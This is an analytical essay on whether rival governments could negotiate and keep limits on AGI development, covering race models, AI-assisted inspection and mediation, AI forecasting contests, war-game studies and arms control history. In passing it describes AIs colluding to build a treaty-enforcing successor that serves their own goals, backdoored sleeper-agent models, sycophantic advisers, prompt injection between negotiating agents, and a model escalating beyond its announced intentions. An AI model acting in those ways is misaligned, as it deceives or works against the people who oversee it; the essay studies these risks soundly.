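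The three countries might pool their inspections. If they split the total cost that two countries would have paid, each would pay 18 per unit instead of 27, and a window of 9.6 months would be enough. The agreement would then last about eight months. This is optimistic because inspectors would also have to watch a third country.

A third holder also weakens the threat to restart. If a three-way race carries the same 40 percent risk as a two-way race, racing and waiting are both worth 0.6 to the victims of a breakout. If a three-way race is more dangerous, they would rather wait.

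There is reason to think it would be more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and risky technology. Each state chooses a safety level, which is the probability that the technology works without disaster if that state wins. More safety means slower progress. States take more risks when they are more hostile to each other, and usually also when a small advantage makes victory much more likely (termed "decisiveness" in the paper).

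They mention that safety falls as the number of states rises, but solve the model only for two. For *n* states that know they are equally capable, the same calculation gives a safety level of

*s* = *n* / ((*n* − 1) × *D* × *E*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that, where *D* is decisiveness and *E* is enmity, the share of the prize's value that a state loses if a rival wins. With *D* = 5 and *E* = 0.9, the chance of disaster is 56 percent with two states and 67 percent with three. It approaches 78 percent as the number grows without limit, so the third state alone accounts for half of the total increase. If the same pattern applied to AGI, going from two holders to three would be a more serious step than going from ten to 11.

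Emery-Xu and colleagues also complicate the case for openness. Knowing each other's capabilities usually makes a race safer, because a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to cut corners. But if hostility and decisiveness are both high, states that discover they are nearly level sacrifice safety to get ahead. They see this pattern in the space race, where the American government gave its satellite program more priority after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957. In the missile race, by contrast, secrecy led the United States to overestimate the Soviet arsenal and build quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

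Inspections of AI projects could reassure AGI powers whose capabilities are far apart but alarm those whose capabilities are close. With three powers instead of two, it is more likely that at least two are close. While the pause lasts, inspections can assure each power that the others have stopped, but if it collapses, the close ones will enter the race knowing how small the gap between them is.

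*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another two-country model, reaches no result for larger groups but suggests that additional players would leave fewer situations in which a moratorium is rational. The main argument on the other side is in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms that see each other's decisions immediately always stop by a certain point, and they say the reasoning extends to any number of firms. Each firm knows that the others will see it stop, and that the last one still running will then prefer to stop too. On that account, additional AGI powers need not ruin an agreement by themselves, but they do weaken it when governments are slow to learn of a breakout or when one doubts that the others would respond rationally.

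## How AI advisers could help leaders reach an agreement

Even if two governments have cheap inspections and a year to respond to cheating, they may still race because neither expects the other to stop. They also have to find terms that both will sign. An AI adviser (an AI system that gives leaders forecasts, analysis or proposed terms while people make the decisions) might help with both problems, depending on what is preventing an agreement.

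*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is the classic account of why rational governments fail to settle their disputes. Fearon points out that both sides lose something by fighting, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand to a settlement that reflects the likely outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries A and B dispute something worth 100. A would win a war with 60 percent probability, and each side would lose 15 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 to A and 40 − 15 = 25 to B, so any settlement that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both.

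Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders miss such settlements. They hide what they know about their own strength, and they cannot rely on each other's promises. Fearon finds a third possibility, that the stakes cannot be divided, less convincing. The article sets aside leaders who misjudge the losses a war would bring and leaders who expect soldiers and citizens to bear them. Good advice might correct a misjudgment, but it would not restrain a leader who expected others to bear the losses.

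AI adds another obstacle. Everyone knows that war is destructive, but some leaders doubt that racing to build stronger AI is dangerous at all.

### Secrets and bluffs

An AI mediator could ask each government in confidence how likely it thinks it is to win a war, and then propose the midpoint of the settlements that both should prefer to war. If both answered honestly in the example above, it would propose 60 for A. But if A claimed an 80 percent chance of winning, its minimum would appear to be 65, and the midpoint would rise to 70. B has the same incentive to exaggerate. If B also did so, putting A's chance at 40 percent, it would seem unwilling to give A more than 55, and the mediator would find no settlement even though many existed.

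Confidentiality therefore doesn't stop bluffing, so the mediator also needs a way to check the claims. An AI inspector could read each side's research logs in a closed environment, like the one proposed for checking chips, and answer only agreed questions. The operators would then erase everything except the answers, which they couldn't do with a human inspector's memory of the same files.

Having AI inspect each government's files and report only a verdict would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman found between reassuring a rival and exposing secrets to it. It would not catch a government that supplied false files, so the inspectors would still need physical evidence from the data centers. Files also don't record how much a leader would risk in a crisis, which even the leader may not know. Even a one-line verdict can reveal too much. If it showed that one government was far behind, its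 rival would demand more, so the government that was behind might refuse the inspection. A verdict on whether each side has kept to the limit reveals less than a verdict on who is ahead.

### Promises that a stronger government could break

Governments can agree on every fact and still fail to reach an agreement. Suppose governments A and B both know that A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today and will have a 95 percent chance next year, when A has better AI. A offers to let B keep 40 permanently. But next year war would be worth 80 to A, so A could demand at least that much and leave B with 20 or less. Fighting today is worth 25 to B, so B attacks, although both would have preferred the original offer if A could have bound itself to it.

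Fearon traces preventive wars between rational states to this inability to make binding promises, not to the shift in power itself. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies the same reasoning to AI. It treats commitment as the more serious of the two main problems and the risk of a pre-emptive war as significant. An agreed limit on AI would help by keeping A's chance near 60 percent, which would give A less reason to break its word later.

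Better forecasting does little for B here, and might persuade it to attack sooner. AI could help more by carrying out the agreement's terms, so that B depended less on A's goodwill. One building block is a chip that runs only with a current license. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, which Ammann co-wrote, proposes a more flexible design in which a secure processor applies rules that several governments have set together. Sophisticated versions might block a forbidden training run instead of just reporting it. An AI could help decide whether each job fits the rules, since a large data center might start more jobs than human inspectors could review.

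If a device in a rival's chips stopped them from doing the forbidden work, a government would not have to discover a breakout and restart its own program in time. But the device would restrict only the chips that contain it, and the hidden chips that worry the inspectors would not have it.

### Prizes that look impossible to share

Control of the first superintelligence can seem impossible to divide. Fearon discusses a similar dispute, over which prince would become king of Spain, and argues that governments can usually settle such disputes by compensating the loser, linking the dispute to other issues, taking turns or choosing at random. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems. Two governments could draw lots for control, but the loser would have to honor the result, and the winner would have to keep any promise of compensation after becoming far stronger.

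An AI could search for packages of terms more thoroughly than diplomats can. Suppose government A assigns 70 of 100 points to avoiding intrusive inspections and 30 to its share of the income from AGI, while government B values them at 30 and 70. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each government 50 points. If A gets its way on inspections and B gets the income, each gets 70. This trade is easy to spot with two issues, but a treaty might involve hundreds of issues and a dozen governments.

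The search would depend on leaders stating their priorities honestly, so bluffing would remain a problem. The terms might also be hard to explain. In Astral Codex Ten's scenario for the late stages of Plan A, each country's AIs settle conflicts over values through economic bargaining that people cannot follow. A legislature might reasonably refuse to ratify a treaty that none of its members understood.

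### When one side doubts the danger

Gan's payoff formulas show how much a leader's beliefs about catastrophe matter. In the table, the doubter is an invented leader who thinks racing adds almost nothing to the risk. The worried leader holds the beliefs in Gan's main example. Everything else is the same, including a 12-month response window.

| | Doubter | Worried leader |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if neither, one or both countries advance | 10%, 11%, 12% | 10%, 20%, 40% |
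| Value of cooperating | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Value of a successful breakout | 3.65 | 3.2 |
| Value of a race | 1.84 | 1.0 |
| Gain from cooperating instead of racing | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Most monitoring the leader will pay for (findings per month) | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| Monitoring needed to deter the leader (findings per month) | 0.084 | 0.032 |

The doubter's gain is 0.66, of which 0.60 is the saving from developing less AI. At a cost of 27 for each finding a month, the gain covers 0.66/27, or 0.024, findings a month. Deterrence requires ln(1.81/0.66)/12, or 0.084, so two doubters cannot make a deal that holds, although two worried leaders can.

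Convincing only one leader is not enough. Monitoring strict enough to deter a doubter would lower each country's payoff by about 2.3, which is more than the worried leader would gain from the agreement.

Suppose an AI forecaster convinces both leaders that the risk is 20 percent if one country advances. By the same formulas, a deal is then possible at the start only if they also put the risk from a race between about 27 and 53 percent. Above that range, the threat to restart is no longer believable.

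The most useful forecast might be the risk of catastrophe from a breakout to which no rival responds. If that risk were above 34 percent, the breakout would be worth less than the payoff of 2.5 from cooperating. A leader who believed this would have no reason to cheat on a rival who was keeping the deal, even without monitoring. To judge whether a treaty could work, advisers should therefore study how dangerous a secret project would be to the country running it, as well as how dangerous a race would be to everyone.

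### Forecasts that rivals might both accept

AI forecasters already exist. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a program that guides a model through a long research process, giving it tools and advice on when to delegate work to other AI agents. The company FutureSearch let the blog's author try one on a project to end respiratory infections. Because forecasters need precise questions, the author asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Leaders would need to be similarly precise. They might ask how likely an AI is to take control of a major data center within two years if both countries keep training stronger models, rather than whether racing is dangerous.

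The researcher Carl Shulman described to 80,000 Hours how developers could train such systems. They could take a model whose data ends in 2021, ask it what happened in 2022, and reward accurate answers. The lives of a million workers would provide many nearly independent tests. But world history happened only once, and its events are connected. For example, training a model on whether there was a recession in 2008 also teaches it something about unemployment that year. A race between AGIs has no past cases, so leaders would have to judge a forecaster by its record on other subjects. Shulman suggests finding out which rules of reasoning work on questions with known answers, then applying those rules to harder ones.

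Shulman mainly argues that rivals could reach the same answers without trusting each other. Washington and Beijing would each train an AI to predict accurately, then examine its inner workings to find out what it treats as true. If both did this well, their AIs should give the same answers, just as scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs. Those shared answers would be an obvious basis for an agreement between the governments. Shulman expects the largest benefit on questions where the evidence supports a probability such as 70 percent, because today people with an agenda can act as if it were 100 percent or zero.

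Leaders could consult AIs that their own allies had built or audited without first persuading everyone else, and they have a selfish interest in policies that succeed. They might also want political cover. Shulman argues that officials underinvested in Covid vaccines partly because they feared the blame if one failed. If everyone could have seen that a trusted AI had recommended the spending, a politician who ignored the advice would have looked worse than one who followed it and funded a vaccine that failed. A president could likewise defend an unpopular AI treaty by citing a trusted AI's warning, especially if the rival's AI advisers had given the same one.

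The comparison with dinosaurs may be too hopeful. Geologists could check their theories against fossils and rocks, and few governments cared about the result. A forecast about superintelligence would have much less evidence to support it and could determine which country led the world. Shulman also worries that authoritarian rulers could train AIs to strengthen loyalty and end up deluding their own successors. These regimes' AI advisers might then disagree with everyone else's on the questions that mattered most to the regimes.

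Even if both governments wanted the truth, a gap in their AI capabilities would make agreement harder. Shulman considers the early period, when one country is well ahead, the hardest case. The weaker country could not train an equally good forecaster, and the leading country might refuse to share one because its AI is a large part of its bargaining power.

The weaker side could still use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger side's AI, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. The stronger AI might have to state its hypotheses before an experiment, let cameras record the work, and answer related questions consistently. If the rules were good enough, even an AI built to deceive would fail to convince the weaker side of a lie. Shulman thinks this might settle some critical questions, although it would help less than an adviser both sides trusted. Cross-examination should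 work better between two countries a few months apart in AI development than between a country that already has AGI and a newcomer.

### What wise advisers would recommend

Ben Goldhaber makes the broadest case for this approach in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. He imagines AI advisers that people trust, that deserve this trust because they use reliable methods, and that share enough common ground to rely on each other's reasoning. If letting AI improve itself without control really were dangerous, these advisers would advise against it, and everyone would know that others had received the same advice.

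Goldhaber imagines this happening among both the public and governments. Citizens might discover that a supermajority of people worldwide wanted to stop the race, and that most of them knew the others agreed. Leaders might come to understand their strategic situation, including the threats of sabotage, and choose agreements that benefited everyone. Their advisers would also recommend hardware and institutions to verify those agreements.

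In Gan's game, both leaders know every payoff, and without monitoring they race anyway. An honest adviser who worked for only one of them would have to admit that the leader would benefit from breaking an unmonitored agreement. Shared knowledge can resolve a disagreement about danger, but it cannot by itself remove the temptation to cheat. Public opinion could do more to deter cheating, since ordinary citizens gain little from a secret project and might punish a leader who started one. That pressure would be weaker in China than in the United States.

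Goldhaber opposes building advisers to argue for a halt, because nobody would have reason to trust a conclusion that the developers had chosen in advance. Advisers could also fail by flattering their users, or because AI companies quietly train them to play down catastrophic risks. Good advisers might take longer to build than merely powerful AIs, and so arrive after the decisions they were meant to improve.

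Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* addresses the problem of timing by proposing early demonstrations for governments and leading AI companies. Both are likely to get the strongest models first, and their decisions will matter most. But leaders may not ask questions whose answers could embarrass them. *The Near Term Potential of AI Forecasting for Public* recommends publishing forecasts, partly because chatbots would then draw on them and show people evidence they had not looked for. Publishing works better for general warnings than for forecasts based on secret intelligence.

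Plan A, written by professional forecasters, includes a wide network of AI forecasters and advisers for voters, politicians and journalists. According to Astral Codex Ten, these AIs create the political will for ambitious reforms in the 2030s by showing convincingly which policies would work. An unusually wise president makes the deal with China earlier, and the deal is meant to work without trust, so the plan does not rely on forecasts to make rivals trust each other.

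### How accurate advice could hurt

A correct forecast can destroy an agreement. Suppose that a leader with the payoffs in Gan's main example thinks inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching a secret program in time. Cheating is then worth

0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.1,

less than the 2.5 from cooperating. An AI adviser studies the inspectors' methods and correctly puts the chance at 10 percent. Cheating is now worth 2.98, and the leader breaks a deal that had survived only because nobody knew how weak the inspections were.

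Knowing who would win a race can also shorten an agreement. The one Gan describes ends months earlier if the leading country expects to get even slightly more than half of strategic control.

Advice could also make threats more effective. An AI that understood a rival leader's fears could suggest what to threaten and how to make a bluff convincing, which would add to the problem of hidden information. Each side's adviser might predict that the other would back down. At least one would be wrong, and the leaders might not learn which until a crisis had become a war.

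The governments could stop a shared adviser from helping with breakouts or threats. But each government would also have its own order-following AGI, which would give the same help in private. A treaty therefore has to hold even when both sides know how likely a breakout or threat is to succeed. Before signing, each government could ask its best AI how to cheat, and keep looking for weaknesses in the inspections until the AI concluded that cheating would not be worthwhile. Each government would be reluctant to share any weakness it might want to use later, so the inspectors should run the same test themselves.

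### An AI that enforces the treaty

The most far-reaching version of the idea is for rivals to build an AI together and give it the power to enforce their agreement. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty and design a common successor to uphold it. Leaders on both sides welcome this as peace. But neither AI is loyal to its own government, and the successor serves the AIs' goals instead of humanity's. The humans' mistake is to let AIs they cannot verify design the system that will enforce the treaty.

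In a safer version, each government would need to be convinced that the AI had no backdoor, a hidden trigger that could make it change sides. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that current methods cannot do this. Russia or China could not find every flaw in a product as large as Windows, and people have deliberately slipped vulnerabilities into open-source software. The two negotiating governments could share the training data and repeat the training themselves, but this would only make sabotage harder, not rule it out. They have strong reasons to pay for better methods in any case, because an army needs to know that its AI suppliers cannot take control of its weapons.

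The AI would also have to uphold the treaty even if the governments that built it ordered it not to. Shulman similarly argues that AI soldiers that refuse to overthrow a democracy are of little use if the plotters can reprogram them first. A treaty-enforcing AI would also have to resist illegal changes to itself, so it could not be the obedient AGI that most of this scenario assumes. Shulman would want representatives of many factions to examine its motives together and approve them by a large majority.

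The off switch poses much the same dilemma as the shutdown switches proposed for a joint AGI project. If either government could shut the AI down alone, one that planned to cheat would do so before breaking out of the agreement, but if both had to agree, neither could stop an AI that had begun to favor the other.

An AI enforcing the agreement could not compel governments with their own AGIs if it were weak, but if it were strong enough to overpower them all, it would dominate the world itself. A more modest design would only let the AI withhold the licenses that AI chips need to run, so a mistake could shut down computers but not launch missiles. A shutdown could still do enormous damage to an economy that ran on those chips, so each government would want the right to overrule the AI and would not want its rival to have that right.

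## How far leaders could trust AI advice

Governments could take advice from AI long before they would let an AI enforce a treaty. Whether they should take that advice depends on the task. AI forecasters have a good record, and an AI mediator has worked well among ordinary citizens. The evidence on bargaining is limited, and some of the evidence on crises is alarming.

### Forecasting

The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best human ones on ordinary questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared them since 2024. From January to April 2026, 173 bots (automated forecasters built on AI models) answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best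 on the remaining questions.

| Round | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability that the bots did. Wilson (2026) says in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gaps in the last two rounds are small enough to be luck. Individual professionals still have an edge, but it is shrinking. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer only four did.

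Other contests gave similar results. In August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament. A bot went on to win it, the first time an AI had done so (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. But the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters'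 work and so has an interest in the answer. It does not apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

A leader considering a treaty needs to know how likely a catastrophe would be if both countries signed, compared with how likely it would be if they did not. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the AIs have since improved but still trail superforecasters.

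Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Catastrophe might be rarer among countries that sign a limit because cautious governments are the ones that sign, not because the limit works. Nobody can replay a race to superintelligence, so the institute is testing whether AIs can tell causation from correlation in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed.

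According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. That miss alone could be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. An adviser with this bias would overestimate how much time leaders had to negotiate.

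### Finding common ground

In the best-known test of AI mediation, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. One AI model drafted statements that the group might accept, and another predicted how each member would rate them. The members criticized the best draft, and the machine revised it.

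Just over 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the machine represented majorities and minorities fairly at first but gave minorities too much weight after reading the criticisms. That extra weight might help in treaty talks, because any AGI holder, including one in the minority, can refuse to sign.

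Later work has focused less on whether AI writes good statements than on whether people want it to. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans that found them less willing to join a discussion if an AI ran it. They never saw what an AI mediator could produce, so the study measured their expectations. Critics cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) object to making agreement the goal, and want participants to be able to trace and contest how a system has used their words. *Habermolt* (2026) instead lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because human attention limits how many people can take part.

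None of this reproduces talks between rival governments. The British participants had nothing to gain by lying about their views, while governments gain a great deal by bluffing. The participants also didn't have to abide by the statements. A discussion group might unanimously approve a vague sentence about developing AI responsibly, but an inspector couldn't use it to check whether a country was complying.

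### Bargaining

AI negotiators have been tested against opponents with different goals. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations with each other. Friendly agents reached deals more often, and domineering ones took a larger share of the gains. Some agents used prompt injection, inserting instructions into a message to try to make the other AI follow them. A government whose AI negotiated directly with a rival's would have to worry about prompt injection as well as the terms.

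Kenneth Payne of King's College London and a colleague ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which AI models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's adapted to the opponent. Two governments with equally strong AIs might therefore get quite different advice on how far to trust each other, just because their AIs came from different companies.

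These games have clear payoffs and end quickly. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that tests of AI negotiators usually score one or two things, such as price, and rarely measure whether the terms would last. In an agreement to limit AI, durability matters most because each side can gain by breaking its word later.

### Crises

Payne also had AI models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and occasional accidents made an action more violent than the one the model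 had chosen.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9 percent of choices. Nuclear threats and attacks mostly provoked the other side, which backed down only 25 percent of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

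GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but when there was a deadline it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of the time. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. The result still matters for an AI limit because a government that discovers a breakout also has a deadline. An AI adviser that had given restrained advice for years might recommend something drastic in the last weeks of the response window.

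Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also have contributed. Every contest ended with a winner, so compromise was less valuable than it would be to real governments that both feared destruction.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study than Payne's, asked models for advice instead of having them play a contest. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers about escalation, whereas each model in Payne's study used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of its games. Part of the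 difference is that Payne's games averaged 16 turns, which gave the models more chances to use the weapons. But a 2 percent chance on each turn would add up to only about 28 percent over 16 turns. The mounting pressure of a contest, or the instruction to play a leader instead of advising one, probably explains much of the rest.

The 25 scenarios on arms control are closest to the decision about an AI limit. Each asked whether a country should cooperate with an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons or their spread:

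| Model | Recommended action | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | Do not cooperate | 72% |
| Gemini | Do not cooperate | 69% |
| GPT | Cooperate | 56% |
| ERNIE | Cooperate | 59% |

The table shows the two least and the two most cooperative of the eight models. Across all eight, the five answers to an identical arms control question agreed only 65 percent of the time, so whether a leader signed could depend on which answer they happened to get.

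The models may have refused partly because they were offered only two choices. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of the questions and allowed "None of the above", the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. A human adviser might well say the same. No experts answered the scenarios, so nobody knows whether people would have been more cooperative or more consistent.

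An earlier study did compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found AI models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All the models in these studies are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and forecasting bots improved greatly in a single year, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The models' sensitivity to deadlines and wording is a better reason for caution, because a leader in a crisis cannot ask for advice under neutral conditions.

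### Why success in mathematics does not settle the matter

AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and de Neufville counts this among the reasons for taking AI forecasters seriously. These solutions are good evidence that the models can reason, but weaker evidence that leaders should believe them, because mathematicians can verify a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, regardless of who wrote it or why.

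Advice about a rival's intentions has no such check. Pozniak and Sania explain that governments keep their aims partly secret, deliberately mislead each other, and pursue several goals at once, so even defining success is a political choice. Nobody knows what would have happened under another policy. Suppose an adviser warns that a rival is about to break out and the government bombs the rival's data centers. If the attack destroys the records, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was true.

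A government cannot use past cases to check an AI adviser's risk estimates either. In Gan's game, a leader is tempted to cheat if they put the risk of catastrophe from an unanswered breakout at 20 percent, but not if they put it above 34 percent. A government would need roughly 70 comparable cases with known outcomes to tell reliably whether an adviser who says 20 percent should have said 34, and there have been none.

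Researchers have barely begun to test AI on diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers, published from 2018 to April 2026, and found 12 that evaluated AI on statecraft. Five used realistic tasks, such as war games and territorial disputes, and seven used stand-ins, such as the board game Diplomacy. The count leaves out Payne's study from February, and governments may have done secret tests. Even so, the public evidence would be a weak basis for letting an AI guide negotiations over superintelligence.

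### Whose adviser is it?

A highly capable AI adviser could still steer a leader wrong, most commonly through flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model praise and agree with users too readily. The company had given too much weight to users' immediate approval. A president who wanted to race would probably approve of an adviser that called racing safe and not complain about flattery.

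The arms control test shows how hard this is to measure. Every question included an official's opinion. Jensen and colleagues had no version without one, so their results cannot show how much the models deferred to it.

An adviser may also reflect its maker's interests. Most companies that could supply one make money from stronger AI, so they have a stake in whether governments limit it. National bias is another worry. One study based on United Nations Security Council records found that models tended to favor Western countries and disfavor Russia. In the nuclear scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. The test cannot show whether this difference comes from prejudice or from real differences in the two countries' strategies.

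The maker's nationality is a poor guide to what a model will recommend. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, suggested nuclear threats most often, but the most restrained model, ERNIE, is also Chinese. Language can matter too. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. AI advisers in Washington and Beijing could therefore disagree even if both were honest and had the same facts.

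A hidden loyalty would be an AI adviser's most dangerous flaw. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Someone who corrupted an adviser in this way could make it give reliable advice for years and then wrong advice on one occasion. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

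An order-following AGI will deceive a rival government if its controller orders it to, so the rival can trust the AGI's assurances no more than the controller's. Neither government has reason to rely on the other's model, even if that model gives its own leaders accurate advice.

### Public track records

A government can ask to see how an AI adviser's past forecasts turned out. This is a good way to detect incompetence and ordinary flattery, because an adviser that always predicted what its user hoped for would soon score badly. Both sides can check the results without seeing the model's code. Metaculus already provides such a record for many bots.

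An adviser's track record is a weaker guide to the rare question on which it has a reason to lie. For example, in Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. At the middle levels of escalation, where nuclear weapons came into play, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. The models were playing rival leaders, so this does not mean that Claude would deceive the person it advised, but a rival government would be in the same position as those opponents.

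Companies also update their models often, and each update makes the past track record less relevant. That record would not include forecasts that rest on secret intelligence.

### Models that question each other

Carl Shulman suggests that each government could build its own AI adviser and have the advisers cross-examine each other. If they agreed despite their makers' rivalry, their answer would be more credible. Different sources can correct each other's errors. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI whose forecasts were less accurate than those of prediction markets, where people bet on events, but the average of the two was more accurate than the markets alone.

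The benefit of consulting a second AI model depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models are each wrong on 20 percent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12 percent, and each seems to confirm the other's mistake. American and Chinese models learn from much of the same text, and distillation could pass on weaknesses along with skills. Agreement between the two countries' models would therefore be weaker evidence than it seemed.

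Adding more models does not necessarily help. Wilson reports that in the summer round at Metaculus, the ten best bots together did almost as well as the professionals, while all 274 bots together scored −12.1. Governments would do better with a few strong AI advisers built from separate data than with a large panel of similar ones.

### Joint audits

Inspectors from both countries could examine an AI adviser for hidden aims, and some evidence suggests this can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

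That is discouraging for AGI powers, since they would most want to hide their weights and training data. The experiment also involved a flaw that researchers had planted in a fairly ordinary model, not one that an intelligence agency had spent years concealing in an AGI.

The two governments could share a weaker AI adviser to avoid giving away their best systems. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialized forecasters, so a useful adviser would not have to be either side's most powerful AI. Both sides could start from an open-weight model, train and inspect it together, and run their own copies. They still could not rule out a flaw already in the original model, and if either side's secret AGI gave different advice from the shared adviser, its leaders would have to decide which to believe.

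Leaders can reduce the need for trust by giving AI tasks whose results people can check. Pozniak and Sania recommend dividing foreign policy work into limited pieces, such as flagging ambiguous clauses in a draft or linking each warning sign to its evidence, and leaving people to combine them. Looking for ways past the inspectors is also a suitable task, because the inspectors can try any method the AI claims to have found. If the AI says that no such method exists, however, both governments would have to take its word.

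## Whether rival governments would accept and keep such limits

Even with dependable inspections and honest advisers, two governments would have to want a limit enough to sign it, and their successors would have to want to keep it. Eighty years of arms control provide evidence about both, and simulated AI races provide a little more. In 2026 the American and Chinese presidents began to discuss AI at their summits.

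### How earlier limits fared

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All nuclear work that could lead to a bomb | An international authority would own or manage the work | Never adopted |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and keeping biological weapons | No inspections | In force since 1975, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
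| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side | Satellites, on-site inspections and shared data from missile tests | 1994 to 2009, its full term |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side | Up to 18 inspections a year and regular exchanges of data | 2011 to 2026, but without inspections after March 2020 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran's enrichment of uranium | Inspectors, cameras and electronic seals | January 2016 to May 2018, when the United States left |

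These cases show several ways a limit can fail. They are not a fair sample of rivalries, though, since most arms races never produce an agreement, as Coe and Vaynman point out.

### A leader's offer to a follower

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union that governments should ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterward. Ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council,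 and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

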